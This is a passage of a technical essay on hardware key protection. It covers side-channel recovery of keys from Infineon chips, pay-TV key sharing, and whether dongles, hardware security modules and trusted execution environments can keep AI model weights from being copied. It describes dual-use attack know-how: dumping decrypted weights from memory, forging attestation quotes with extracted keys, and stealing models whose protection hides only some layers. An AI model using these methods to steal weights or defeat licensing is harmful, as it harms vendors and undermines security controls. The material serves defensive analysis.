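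Roche's equipment cost roughly 10,000 euros, and he needed only a few minutes of measurements on the opened device, followed by further computing. Finding the weakness took much longer. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes Roche's work as a two-year project with many dead ends. Kondziela, a researcher at the security company NCC Group, tried to repeat it in two weeks with a homemade probe, a loop of wire half a millimetre across. He captured the signal that leaks the key but ran out of time before recovering a key. His result suggests that a skilled engineer can make the measurement, though the analysis is still difficult.

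The best-known affected product was the YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) covers YubiKey 5 devices with firmware before 5.7.0 and rates the severity as moderate, because an attacker needs the device itself and specialised equipment. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) gives the same rating for its iShield Key 1.

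These ratings assume the attacker is a thief, so they are of little use to a broadcaster or software vendor, whose attacker owns the device.

At least one dongle maker, Wibu-Systems, was affected. It reported that the firmware of its CmDongles contained the Infineon library, according to an advisory from CERT@VDE (2025) on the CODESYS Key, a dongle based on CodeMeter. CERT@VDE is a German body that coordinates security reports for industrial products. Its *Phoenix Contact* (2025) advisory covers a licence stick from the industrial manufacturer of that name. According to this second advisory, an attacker could create licences for arbitrary CmDongles and distribute them on a large scale, and nobody could distinguish them from genuine ones.

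Wibu-Systems (2016) said in a press release that its evaluated smart card chips protected against side-channel attacks and made it "practically impossible" to access private keys. That claim was evidently too strong. But EUCLEAK recovers only signing keys. It doesn't directly expose the keys a CmDongle uses to decrypt a program, so it wouldn't unlock Roofcalc's timber table by itself.

The Phoenix Contact advisory recommends controlling access to dongles, especially Firm Security Boxes, which vendors use to issue licences. This is sensible advice for a vendor, who can lock the box in a safe. Wibu-Systems fixed the flaw in firmware 4.52, but a customer who wanted to attack his own dongle would have no reason to install the update.

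Yubico's customers can't install firmware updates because the company blocks them in hardware for security reasons. Yubico said it would decide on replacements case by case, as heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports. Early reports to heise online indicated that it was turning down individuals. The German security agency BSI recertified three Infineon security chips for computers with corrected software and was still reviewing other products, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

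heise online's *Digital Health* reports that D-Trust, which issues electronic identity cards to German doctors, began replacing affected cards in January 2026, more than a year after Roche's publication. An attacker would have needed the doctor's PIN as well as the card.

### Sharing keys from an intact card

A pirate with a genuine card doesn't need to extract its permanent key. The card gives the receiver the content key by design, so he can record that key on its way to the receiver and send it to other people. Their receivers can use it immediately because they are all unscrambling the same broadcast. This would work even if nobody could extract the permanent key from the chip.

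The amount of data is tiny. VideoCrypt's keys required

60 bits / 2.5 seconds = 24 bits per second

and a two-hour film used 2,880 keys, or about 22 kilobytes. The film itself might take up several gigabytes in digital form.

Kuhn describes two versions of the attack. In the live version, which was only a proposal at the time, a card owner would send each key to other viewers by wire or radio as the card produced it. The offline version was already common. A card owner recorded the keys for one programme, such as an episode of *Star Trek*, and published them on a web page. Other people recorded the scrambled broadcast on an ordinary video recorder, downloaded the keys, and played the tape through their receivers while a computer imitated the card. They could also record the broadcaster's messages along with a programme and have a card owner produce the keys later.

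Live sharing became common with digital television, once people had permanent internet connections and receivers that could run additional software. A card's response time limits how many channels it can serve, but not how many viewers. A card that needs 0.2 seconds per answer can supply keys for 50 channels if each key lasts ten seconds. The pirate's server can then copy each key to as many viewers as its connection allows.

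One pay-TV card can serve many viewers because everyone watching the same channel needs the same content key. A dongle that runs part of Roofcalc is harder to share, since carpenters with different roofs send it different inputs and each calculation takes up some of the dongle's time. Any device that gives out one key for all customers has the same weakness as the pay-TV card, including a token that releases the key to an AI model.

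### New cards and separate keys

Broadcasters could replace the cards, and had to plan for it. Issuing a new generation stops clones of the old cards from working, provided the broadcaster also stops sending messages that the old cards understand. At an assumed $10 per card, including delivery, replacement would cost a broadcaster with five million subscribers $50 million, while the pirates would have to analyse only one new card. Replacement doesn't prevent key sharing, because a pirate can subscribe again.

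If each card has its own permanent key, the broadcaster can shut out a cloned card and all its copies without affecting other cards. But whenever the broadcaster changes the shared secret that cards use to obtain content keys, it must send each card a separate message, which takes up a lot of bandwidth.

Kuhn proposes a compromise with a pool of 300 keys in ten rows of 30. Each card receives one key from every row. If pirates open some cards, the broadcaster stops using the keys they contained and sends updates under the others. It has to replace a genuine card only if the pirates know all ten of its keys. After they open C cards, the share of cards that need replacing is

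(1 − (29/30)ᶜ)¹⁰

With 20 opened cards, the share is about 0.08%, or roughly 840 in a million. The scheme works much less well against a larger operation with 100 opened cards, where the share is about 71%. Kuhn presents the scheme as an idea and reports no trial of it.

### Tracing a shared card

If each card has its own key, the broadcaster can easily trace a cloned card by buying a clone and checking which key it contains. This doesn't help to trace shared content keys, because every card produces the same ones.

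The broadcaster first has to make the cards behave differently. It could subscribe to the pirate service, briefly send half of its cards a message that gives them a wrong content key, and see whether the pirate service fails. If it does, the shared card is in that half. Halving the group each time would find one card among a million in about 20 rounds. Honest subscribers in the selected groups would also lose their picture for a few seconds, so the broadcaster would have to use a channel that few people were watching.

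A pirate can counter tracing by comparing the answers of several cards. Kuhn warns that a hidden signal in a published key file might identify the card's owner, and recommends a "voter", presumably a program that combines several people's files and keeps the values most of them agree on. Tracing therefore works better against one careless subscriber than against an organised service, which can also replace a blocked card with a new subscription under another name.

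### Binding the card to a receiver

VideoCrypt included a test of whether a card was genuine. The card sent the square of a secret random number, and the receiver answered with a single bit. Depending on this bit, the card had to return either the random number or that number multiplied by the card's secret. The receiver could check either answer without knowing the card's secret.

The test depends on the card using a new X each time. According to Kuhn, the receiver had no memory to store earlier values, so a pirate card could reuse one recorded X and send whichever of the two recorded answers the receiver requested. First-generation receivers did not reject cards that failed the test. A better test would still not have prevented live sharing, because the pirate could forward the receiver's requests to a genuine card.

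A more direct remedy is to bind the card to one receiver. The two share a secret key, and the card encrypts each content key with it before sending it. Someone who records this exchange gets a value that only that receiver can decrypt. The content key appears unencrypted only inside the receiver's main chip, which also decrypts the video.

This stops the simple kind of sharing only if the broadcaster applies it to every receiver. If the broadcaster still supports old receivers that need unencrypted keys, a pirate can share the content keys from a card made for one of them. Those keys also decrypt the newer receivers' broadcasts, as long as old and new receivers get the same signal and the pirate's customers have receivers that accept keys from outside. The broadcaster may therefore have to replace millions of receivers before binding has much effect, and receivers cost more than cards.

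Binding also makes the receiver's chip worth attacking. Some broadcasters have removed the card altogether and keep its keys in that chip. TV Technology's *Cardless security brings battleground inside the chip* reports that developers of countermeasures, such as Cryptography Research, were cautiously optimistic that this would be more secure. They had an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable because the content key no longer crosses a connector that the viewer can reach. However, if attackers break the chip, the broadcaster can no longer respond by posting a new card.

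None of this protects the picture after decryption. A pirate can subscribe, record what his receiver sends to the television, and stream it to his customers, who then need no broadcast receiver. At an assumed 5 megabits a second for each viewer, he has to send about 200,000 times as much data as someone sharing VideoCrypt keys. A telephone line in the 1990s was far too slow for such a stream, but an ordinary home connection can now receive it easily.

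## Keeping a model's decryption key in a token

An AI model can stay valuable to pirates for years, unlike a live football broadcast, which is worth little the next day. Most of the model's value is in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. But some customers want the weights on their own machines to avoid sending patient records or building plans to someone else's server. Dongle makers offer vendors a familiar solution, in which the vendor encrypts the weights and supplies the key in a token, a small device with a secure chip.

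### What dongle makers sell for AI models

Wibu-Systems' *AI, Machine Learning, and Python* (2024) uses the example of a device for detecting Parkinson's disease early. Its manufacturer collects data from sick and healthy people, including skin tests for the protein alpha-synuclein and symptoms such as heartburn, and trains a model on them. A doctor enters a patient's data, and a Python program uses the model to make a prediction. The model's weights are stored in H5, a common file format for large tables of numbers. Wibu-Systems considers this file the main thing to protect, because a competitor who had it could build a comparable device at a fraction of the development cost.

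The manufacturer encrypts both the program and the H5 file with AxProtector Python. The keys are in a CmDongle, in this case a chip built permanently into the device. In *AI, Machine Learning, and Python*, the doctor pays once for a permanent licence, but the manufacturer could instead rent out the device or charge for each prediction. It can encrypt an improved model under a new key, so that only doctors who buy the update can use it. Wibu-Systems also offers a licence container in the cloud and a licence file tied to the computer, which it recommends for cheaper products that need less security.

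Thales offers something similar. In *AI Security*, Dondl and Zunke recommend encrypting the model so that only the right application can decrypt it, and linking decryption to the customer's licence. They name the Sentinel Envelope as the tool but don't specify a dongle.

Thales also considers a competitor who never copies the model file. He gets access to an MRI machine that recognises illnesses, has it label his own images, and trains a new model on them. Thales proposes limiting how many images the machine will classify in a given time. At an assumed 200 images a day, labelling 100,000 would take 500 days.

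Other products protect the program around the model. Wibu-Systems' *KEYnote 48* recommends using AxProtector CTP alongside AxProtector Python. AxProtector CTP obfuscates code during compilation, which makes the program's logic very hard to reconstruct, according to *Wibu-Systems Wins BOLD Awards VI in Cybersecurity for AxProtector CTP*. But someone who wants the weights may not need to understand that logic. Irdeto, known for pay-television security, also sells licensing and protection for models, according to its *AI Model Protection*.

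These are sales descriptions, so they are good evidence of how the products work but not of how well they resist attack. Neither Wibu-Systems nor Thales reports a trial in which someone with a genuine device tried to copy the model.

### One start-up, from encrypted file to readable weights

Wibu-Systems doesn't list the individual messages between the program and the CmDongle, so the table assumes that the token unlocks a content key, as key-holding dongles usually do.

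| Step | What passes between token and host | The weights |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor switches on the device | Nothing | Encrypted on the disk |
| The program asks to use the model | The encrypted content key goes to the token | Encrypted on the disk |
| The token checks the licence and decrypts the content key | The content key, 16 or 32 bytes, goes to the host | Encrypted on the disk |
| The program decrypts the H5 file | Nothing | Readable in the host's memory for the first time |
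| The program loads the weights into its AI library | Nothing | Readable, perhaps also in a graphics processor's memory |
| The doctor requests a prediction | Perhaps a message to count it | Still readable |

Only the permanent key stays in the token. The content key goes to the host, and anyone who gets it can share it, as pay-television pirates did. The host then decrypts the weights into its own memory. As with Sentinel dongles, an encrypted connection doesn't protect the content key or the weights once they are on the host.

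Wibu-Systems says the program reads the file in a "protected environment". This is probably the protected program itself, since the CmDongle only stores the keys. Such a program can hinder debuggers, but its memory is still on somebody else's computer.

In an earlier description of the Python product, Silicon Trust (2021) claims that it keeps code encrypted until the program needs it, and so prevents code from being extracted from memory. This can help with ordinary programs, because a user may not run some of the functions for months. It helps much less with weights, because an ordinary language model uses nearly all of them to produce each word fragment of its output. Even if the program decrypted one layer at a time and erased it afterwards, someone who saved each layer would have the entire model after one fragment.

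Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each fragment of text. Copying one would be a little like collecting the variants in Blurry Box, but a varied set of questions would probably bring most of the weights into memory fairly soon.

### Why the token can't do the rest

The vendor could avoid this exposure if the whole model ran inside the token. Suppose that Roofcalc's vendor adds an assistant that answers questions about roof construction, and that a large building firm installs it on its own server. The assistant is a language model with 70 billion weights, each of which takes two bytes:

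70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 GB

The larger Guardant Code dongle has 352 KB of flash memory for the vendor's code and data, so storing the weights would take about 390,000 dongles. Each dongle also has only about 20 KB of working memory. In a model of this size, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next might have 8,192 entries and take up 16 KB.

The server could instead store the encrypted weights and send them through the token, which would decrypt them as they passed. At the full USB 2.0 rate of 480 megabits a second, one pass would take

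140 × 10⁹ × 8 bits / (480 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 2,333 seconds

or 39 minutes. Many small devices use the older USB rate of 12 megabits a second, at which it would take 26 hours. A faster connection would solve this problem, since at 5 gigabits a second the transfer would take less than four minutes. But the token would then be sending the decrypted weights back to the server, where the building firm could save them.

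The token could keep the weights secret only if it also did the calculations. To produce one word fragment, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, or about 140 billion in all. At 100 million operations a second, a generous speed for a small chip, this takes

140 × 10⁹ / (100 × 10⁶) = 1,400 seconds

or more than 23 minutes. An answer of 300 fragments would take almost five days. Since the token can't store the weights, the server would also have to send all of them again for each fragment.

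A token can protect a large model's permanent key, but either the content key or the decrypted weights must reach the host. Avoiding this requires a protected processor much more powerful than a small token.

Very small models are an exception. Researchers have found a 60 KB face detector in a phone app, which would fit easily into Guardant Code's flash. A vendor could consider running it in the dongle, though it might be too slow for video.

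### How often researchers recovered encrypted models

No one seems to have published a test of a model whose decryption key was kept in a dongle. The closest evidence comes from phone apps that decrypt a model on the user's phone. An app can't hide its key as well as a secure chip can. But researchers usually took the decrypted model from the phone's memory, and that attack doesn't depend on where the key is stored.

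Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) made the first large study of how mobile apps protect their models, *Mind Your Weight(s)*. They collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all, so anyone could copy them from the app's installation file.

The researchers selected 82 of the apps with apparently encrypted models and tried to save the models from memory. They used a simple tool to find out what a competent but not exceptional attacker could do. They could not run the model in most of the apps, for example because some required a local phone number and others a local bank account. The model ran in 29 apps, and the researchers recovered it from 18. The paper gives this as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. The 18 successes affected many more products, because 347 apps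 used the same models and protection.

Extra encryption didn't necessarily help. One loan app encrypted its models individually, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive as well. The models still appeared unencrypted in memory, because the app had to decrypt them fully before using them. The simplest method, copying the model just before the app freed the memory that held it, worked for 12 of the 15 models that Sun and colleagues list individually.

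In this study, only 3.6% of the apps in one Chinese store used machine learning on the phone, and 66% of those had encrypted models. Dondl and Zunke wrongly cite the study as showing that about two thirds of trending Chinese apps used machine learning and had protection against copying.

To add hidden ownership marks to models in finished apps, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, first had to extract the models. In 403 apps from Google Play, they found 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. The 2020 method recovered 7 of the encrypted models (33%), and their own method recovered 19 (90%).

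The older method sometimes recovered models without the description of their inputs and outputs, which made them unusable. In other cases, the app used an unfamiliar decryption function, and the tool saved a part of memory that contained no model. Huang and colleagues addressed the first problem by following the app while it ran and collecting the missing descriptions. They also ran every recovered model on random data to check that it worked. Extracting a 27 MB encrypted model from a skin cancer app took about a minute.

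The sample of encrypted models is small, and two more failures would have lowered the success rate from 90% to 81%. The study covers only models in the TensorFlow Lite format, most of them smaller than 30 MB. A 140 GB model on a server would take longer to copy, but the server's owner has far better access to its memory than an ordinary phone user has to the phone's.

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that such attacks are less reliable than these success rates imply. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al.) covers 71 works on models that run on users' devices. It summarises a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models, and reports that methods based on memory or side channels often fail on real apps. It also describes DeMistify, a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps (83%). Most apps don't encrypt their models, so this figure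 is probably not a success rate against encryption. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo et al.) also describes a gap between research on model extraction and its use in practice.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in a second paper titled *SoK*, agree that an app exposes an encrypted model when it decrypts it for use. But they call stealing such models "far from trivial", because developers may use their own encryption and their own AI software. An attacker may then find data in memory but be unable to turn it into a complete, working model. This is a good reason to doubt that one tool will work on every app. It is less reassuring for the maker of the Parkinson's device, because a competitor who wants that one model can work on it for months.

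*TZ-LLM* (2025), a proposal for protecting language models on phones, cites an earlier study for the claim that attackers can take the weights from memory if an app only encrypts the model file. It doesn't measure this separately.

Many companies still don't encrypt their models, including some with plenty of resources. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files that Apple had shipped with its own operating systems and found readable weights in 368 (32%). The other 68% weren't necessarily encrypted, because the test could only detect weights stored in known forms. Apple may consider many of these models not worth protecting. Some sort text messages or predict battery use, and are of little use to a competitor.

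### What a token still does well

A token is very effective against a thief who gets only the disk. He can't decrypt the 140 GB file without the content key, and he can't guess a 128-bit key. The token also protects a backup that someone leaves on a train, or an old drive that the building firm sells without erasing it.

This protection depends on keeping the token and the disk apart. The building firm can lock a USB token in a safe while the server is off. The CmDongle in the Parkinson's device is part of the hardware, so nobody can remove it and use it elsewhere. However, a thief who takes the device gets both the encrypted model and the chip that unlocks it.

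The vendor can also deliver the encrypted weights and the token separately, for example by offering the weights as a download and sending the token by courier. Someone who intercepts only one of them can't run the model. If the token gets lost on the way, the vendor can encrypt the weights under another key and send a new token.

Encryption can protect a model against changes as well as copying. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in the weights of an Apple model that predicts whom the user will contact. The edit reversed the model's answer for seven of eight test inputs, but it required a jailbroken test device, meaning one with Apple's restrictions removed. A program that checks the encrypted file with a message authentication code will reject a file altered on disk, though the check doesn't cover changes to the weights once they are in memory. This protection matters for a medical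 device, where a wrong prediction could harm a patient.

Finally, the token can enforce the terms of a licence. It can withhold the content key after a subscription ends, or keep a count of predictions in memory that the customer can't reset. This is probably enough for the doctor, who bought the device to examine patients and has no reason to reverse-engineer the software to avoid a fee.

But the token can't enforce any of this against an operator who is willing to attack the host. The firm's administrator can save the weights during one licensed run, as the carpenter could save the timber table, and load them into other software that doesn't use the token. If a subscription ends while the model is running, the token can't erase the weights from the server's memory. The program has to do that, and an administrator can patch the program so that it doesn't. Thales' limit on the number of images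 has the same weakness, since it restricts a competitor only as long as he uses the protected program.

### A network module instead of a token

Large organisations often keep keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer built for storing and using them. A network module serves many machines at once. A hospital with 40 diagnostic devices could use one module instead of 40 tokens, record every request for a key, and require two employees to approve any change in who may use the key.

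Such a module is also much faster than a USB token. Over a 10-gigabit network, the 140 GB of weights would take just under two minutes to transfer. But like a token, the module would have to give the server either the readable weights or the content key.

Who controls the module matters more. If it is in the building firm's server room, the administrator who could copy the weights may also be in charge of the module. If the vendor keeps it on its own premises, the vendor sees every start-up and can refuse the next one once the firm stops paying. But the assistant then needs a network connection to start, which rules out some customers who wanted a model on their own machines. The vendor still can't see what the administrator does with the weights after a permitted start, unless it releases the key only to hardware that can prove which software it is running.

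The best-known guidance on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues wrote in 2024 for the American research institute RAND. It is mainly about AI companies that keep the weights on their own systems and must defend them against criminals, foreign governments and dishonest employees. Its recommendations include keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

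Each installation at a customer's site adds a copy of the model on a system that the vendor neither runs nor monitors, and the customer decides who has access. A token or module helps by keeping the stored copies encrypted. Nevo and colleagues also recommend protecting the weights while a processor is using them, which key storage alone can't do.

### A licence lasts, a leak happens once

Dongles were designed to enforce licences, and a vendor can recover from a good deal of licence cheating. If someone cracks Roofcalc 4, the vendor loses some sales but can protect Roofcalc 5 differently. An update may also break the crack, and its users may then need a new one. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence for a model, including one licence that 12 companies shared. At the time, one provider charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that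 worked offline, so such sharing may have cost it a lot of money. But a provider that discovers the sharing can change its licensing and keep selling its product.

A copy of the weights doesn't depend on the vendor's program or its updates. Most AI models run in widely available software, and in more than 81% of the apps in the 2020 study, an attacker could use the extracted model directly. A cracker has to repair an enveloped program before it will run without its dongle, but a complete model saved in a standard format may need no repair.

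The number of customers also affects the two risks differently. Suppose that the assistant has 200 customers, and that each has an independent 1% chance per year of cheating. If cheating means running the assistant without paying, the vendor loses about two licence fees a year. If it means copying the weights and publishing them, the chance that this happens at least once within a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

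and after that, anybody can have the model. Giving each customer a different content key doesn't change this result, because the decrypted weights are the same in every copy.

If the vendor releases a much better model every year, a copy of last year's model may not be worth much, and the attacker has to start again with the new release. The Parkinson's model would probably keep its value for longer, since its manufacturer had to collect medical data that a competitor can't easily get.

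After a leak, the vendor has to rely on the law. Ahmadi Bidakhvidi (2026), in slides for the patent firm V.O., writes that trade secrets can protect weights but are "brittle", because a company can lose them through disclosure and has to prove that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. V.O. sells patent advice, so it has an interest in pointing out the weaknesses of trade secrets. A token could at least help show that the vendor took reasonable measures.

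The vendor also has to prove that a competitor's model is a copy. A hidden watermark makes a model give a prearranged answer to a secret test input. *THEMIS* successfully watermarked models in 327 of 403 apps. But Dondl and Zunke warn that a competitor can adapt a stolen model to his own purposes, and that the better he understands its structure, the better he can hide its origin. A watermark is also of little use against someone who publishes the weights anonymously.

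## Running a model, or part of it, inside protected hardware

A token is far too small to run the building firm's assistant, but the vendor can require a server whose chips protect the whole model while it runs. If the customer has no such server, the vendor can protect a small part of the model and run the rest on an ordinary graphics processor.

Both approaches use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that the operating system never receives. An administrator could steal a token-protected model by copying the machine's memory, but copying the TEE's memory yields only encrypted data.

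### From attestation to the first answer

The firm's server proves to the vendor remotely that it has a TEE through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying itself and the software it is running.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a suitable server. Its Intel processors use Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which put an entire virtual machine into a TEE. Its eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors have a confidential computing mode that extends the protection to them, and the chips encrypt the traffic between them.

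For the assistant, the exchange might go as follows. The server starts a virtual machine supplied by the vendor, and the processor calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters it. The virtual machine generates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself. The vendor sends a fresh random number. The processor then signs a statement called a quote:

quote = Sign(hash of the software, public key, random number)

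It signs the quote with an attestation key that Intel has certified. The graphics processors supply a similar report that the vendor can check against Nvidia's certificates. The vendor verifies the signatures, compares the hash with that of the software it released, and checks that the quote contains its random number, which stops the firm from replaying an old one. If everything matches, the vendor encrypts the content key with the public key in the quote and sends it. Only the virtual machine can decrypt it.

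The virtual machine then decrypts the 140 GB of weights and loads them into a graphics processor. According to Asad and Grunseid, the graphics processor releases its session keys only after attestation has succeeded. They measured a transfer rate of about 10 GB a second between the main processor and one B200, so loading would take around 14 seconds, after which employees can use the assistant.

Attestation also guards against patching. If the administrator changes the program so that it saves the weights to disk, the program's hash changes and the vendor withholds the content key. A token alone can't detect the change, because the host controls which messages it receives.

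In return, the vendor has to trust Intel and Nvidia to have designed the chips correctly and to certify only genuine ones. It also has to trust its own program, since the hash shows which program is running but not whether it has a flaw that lets a user read its memory. The building firm has to accept that it can't inspect the program while it runs on the firm's server, although it can block the program's internet access.

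The vendor must also be reachable each time the server starts. In principle, a token on site could check the attestation quote and release the content key instead, but it would need updates listing leaked attestation keys. A TEE also doesn't prevent anyone from training a new model on the assistant's answers.

### The cost in speed

Protecting the whole model slows it down only modestly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4 to 8% drop in throughput on Nvidia's H100, an earlier graphics processor. When the model ran on Intel processors alone, the TEE reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased response time by less than 20%.

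On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of about 1.5% with a large language model spread over four graphics processors, and about 3% with eight. Without their adjustments, standard software lost 30 to 40% in some configurations. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, and they tested only speed and assumed the protection was secure. But they compared speeds on the same machine with the protection on and off, and the earlier H100 results are not far from theirs.

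Most of the loss comes from communication. The encrypted channel adds about 12 microseconds to each command the main processor sends to a graphics processor. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per model step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded the commands in advance and sent them as one package, protection made the step only 4% longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on the H200, where the loss shrank as the server processed more text at once.

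### Attacks through the memory slots

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. The attacks target Intel's TDX; Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect a single program; and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines.

| Attack | Memory type | Protection broken | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
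|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | About $50 | Ability to read and alter protected data |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys and other secrets |

All three exploit the way the processor encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the result depends only on the key, the data and the address where the data is stored:

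c = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted value is the same both times. Suppose one memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1 at each step of a secret calculation, and an attacker sees the encrypted values P, Q, P, P, Q. The attacker can't decrypt them but knows the bits are either 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 or 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Best's 1979 cipher, which also mixed each byte with its address, had the same property.

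WireTap only observes memory traffic. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, its interposer is made of readily available second-hand electronics. Battering RAM interferes with addresses so that two of them lead to the same place in memory. According to a news report quoted on Slashdot, this lets an attacker change protected data as well as read it.

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended the observation to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers are from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker also has to control the operating system, which a server's owner already does. The attack takes three minutes according to a report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), and about 15 minutes according to the forum post *Physical integrity,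 attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

An extracted attestation key lets an attacker sign quotes for software that isn't running in a TEE. The forum post describes a forged TDX quote with nonsensical contents that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. TEE.fail also reports passing Nvidia's attestation while running work on a graphics processor outside the TEE. The building firm could use its server's key in the same way. The vendor would check the forged quote, find nothing wrong, and send the content key to an ordinary computer, where the administrator could decrypt the weights and save them without attacking the graphics processor.

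Each processor has its own attestation key, but a verifier can't tell from a quote whether the key has leaked, as Keysight (2025) notes. The vendor can protect itself against keys stolen elsewhere by accepting quotes only from processors it has registered for its customers. This doesn't help against the building firm, whose processor is registered.

### Outside the makers' threat model

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. A report reproduced by Wombatech (2025) adds that Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, and that none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent. Schneier on Security objects that such protection is supposed to withstand physical access.

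Whether the makers' assumption is realistic depends on who controls the building. A cloud company can lock its server rooms, film them and check who enters. Its customers mostly worry about a dishonest administrator or an intruder who controls the software, and a TEE still helps against both. But when a vendor's model runs at a customer's site, the customer controls the locks and cameras. An employee there could install an interposer over a weekend, and the vendor could not detect it. The assumption is therefore least realistic where a vendor would otherwise have used a token.

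A software update can't fix the problem, because the encryption is built into the processor. Intel once sold processors for ordinary PCs whose memory encryption gave a different result on every write. This encryption resisted the attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for better hardware as unrealistic as of 2026. It proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it operates, which may work for a cloud company. An endorsement from the building firm would give the vendor little assurance, since the firm is the suspected attacker.

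The vendor could supply the server in an enclosure that erases the server's keys if opened, much as IBM protected a whole circuit board in µABYSS. The server would then be more like a very large dongle, and the vendor would have to replace it whenever a false alarm erased the keys.

Some attacks don't need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. They exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run their own code on its security processor. An administrator could do this without opening the case. HyperTheft, an earlier attack that the blog Unmitigated Risk lists under 2024, recovered model weights by observing encrypted memory.

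A TEE still makes theft harder than a token does, because the administrator needs a specialised attack and perhaps an interposer. But a competitor who wants a model worth millions could easily afford $1,000 of equipment.

### Hiding only part of a model

Many computers don't have a suitable graphics processor. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, note that mature support is largely confined to recent Nvidia server models. A main processor's TEE can run the whole model, but the customer loses the speed of the graphics processor. Xiong et al. (2025), in *LoRO*, put the delay at 112 times the normal response time. On phones, *TZ-LLM* tries to fit a language model into TrustZone, the TEE in Arm processors, without taking up too much memory.

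Researchers therefore looked for a part of the model small enough to fit in the TEE but important enough that the rest would be useless without it. One group of designs divides the model by layers, the successive stages of its calculation. If the assistant has 80 layers, the vendor might keep the last one in the TEE and run the other 79 on the ordinary graphics processor with readable weights.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) showed in *No Privacy Left Outside* that this protects little. They observed that vendors usually download a public model and train it further on private data, so the hidden layers still resemble the public model's.

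The attacker first works out which public model the vendor started from. He copies all the readable weights and uses the public model's weights for the rest. Then he sends the protected model some inputs, records its outputs and trains his copy on them. The experiments limited him to less than 1% of the amount of data used to train the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers, each with four sets of pictures. They compared the accuracy of each stolen copy with the accuracy the attacker achieved when the TEE hid the whole model, leaving him only the public model and the hidden model's answers.

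| What the TEE hides | Accuracy of the stolen copy, relative to hiding everything |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 |
| The last layer (DarkneTZ) | 3.92 |
| The first four layers (Serdab) | 4.03 |
| The largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 3.76 |
| The non-linear steps, with the other weights disguised (ShadowNet) | 4.28 |
| Everything | 1.00 |

For example, copies of ResNet18, an image classifier trained on a standard set of small pictures, were 95.9% accurate when no layers were hidden. Hiding the first four layers lowered this only to 93.9%, whereas hiding every layer lowered it to 19.9%. With only those four layers hidden, the attacker still gets a working copy without learning the exact weights in the TEE.

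Hiding more layers helps, but nobody can tell in advance how many are enough. For one of the classifiers, the TEE had to do about 39% of the computation on two of the image datasets, and 100% on the other two, to protect the model as well as if every layer were hidden. A vendor would have to attack its own model repeatedly to find out how many layers to hide, and start again after every update.

These were small classifiers. The attack depends on finding a related public model, so a vendor that trained its model from scratch would be less exposed. But the assistant's vendor makes carpentry software and would almost certainly start from a public language model.

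### Separating the private part before training

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to training the model before dividing it. Training on private data changes weights throughout the model, so both parts contain private information when the vendor divides it afterwards. Their design, TEESlice, divides the model first. The vendor trains small additional pieces, called slices, on the private data and runs them in the TEE. The public model stays unchanged on the graphics processor, so the only readable weights are ones that anyone could have downloaded.

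With TEESlice, the stolen copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as with everything hidden. Zhang and colleagues call this the same level of protection, which slightly overstates the result. In one case the copy reached 30.9% accuracy, compared with 14.6% with everything hidden and 93% with no protection. TEESlice needed less than a tenth of the computation in the TEE that earlier designs did for comparable protection. The method suits the assistant only if small slices can hold what the vendor wants to teach it.

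Microsoft's design, *SLIP* (2024), divides each table of weights by importance. Any such table W is a sum of simple patterns:

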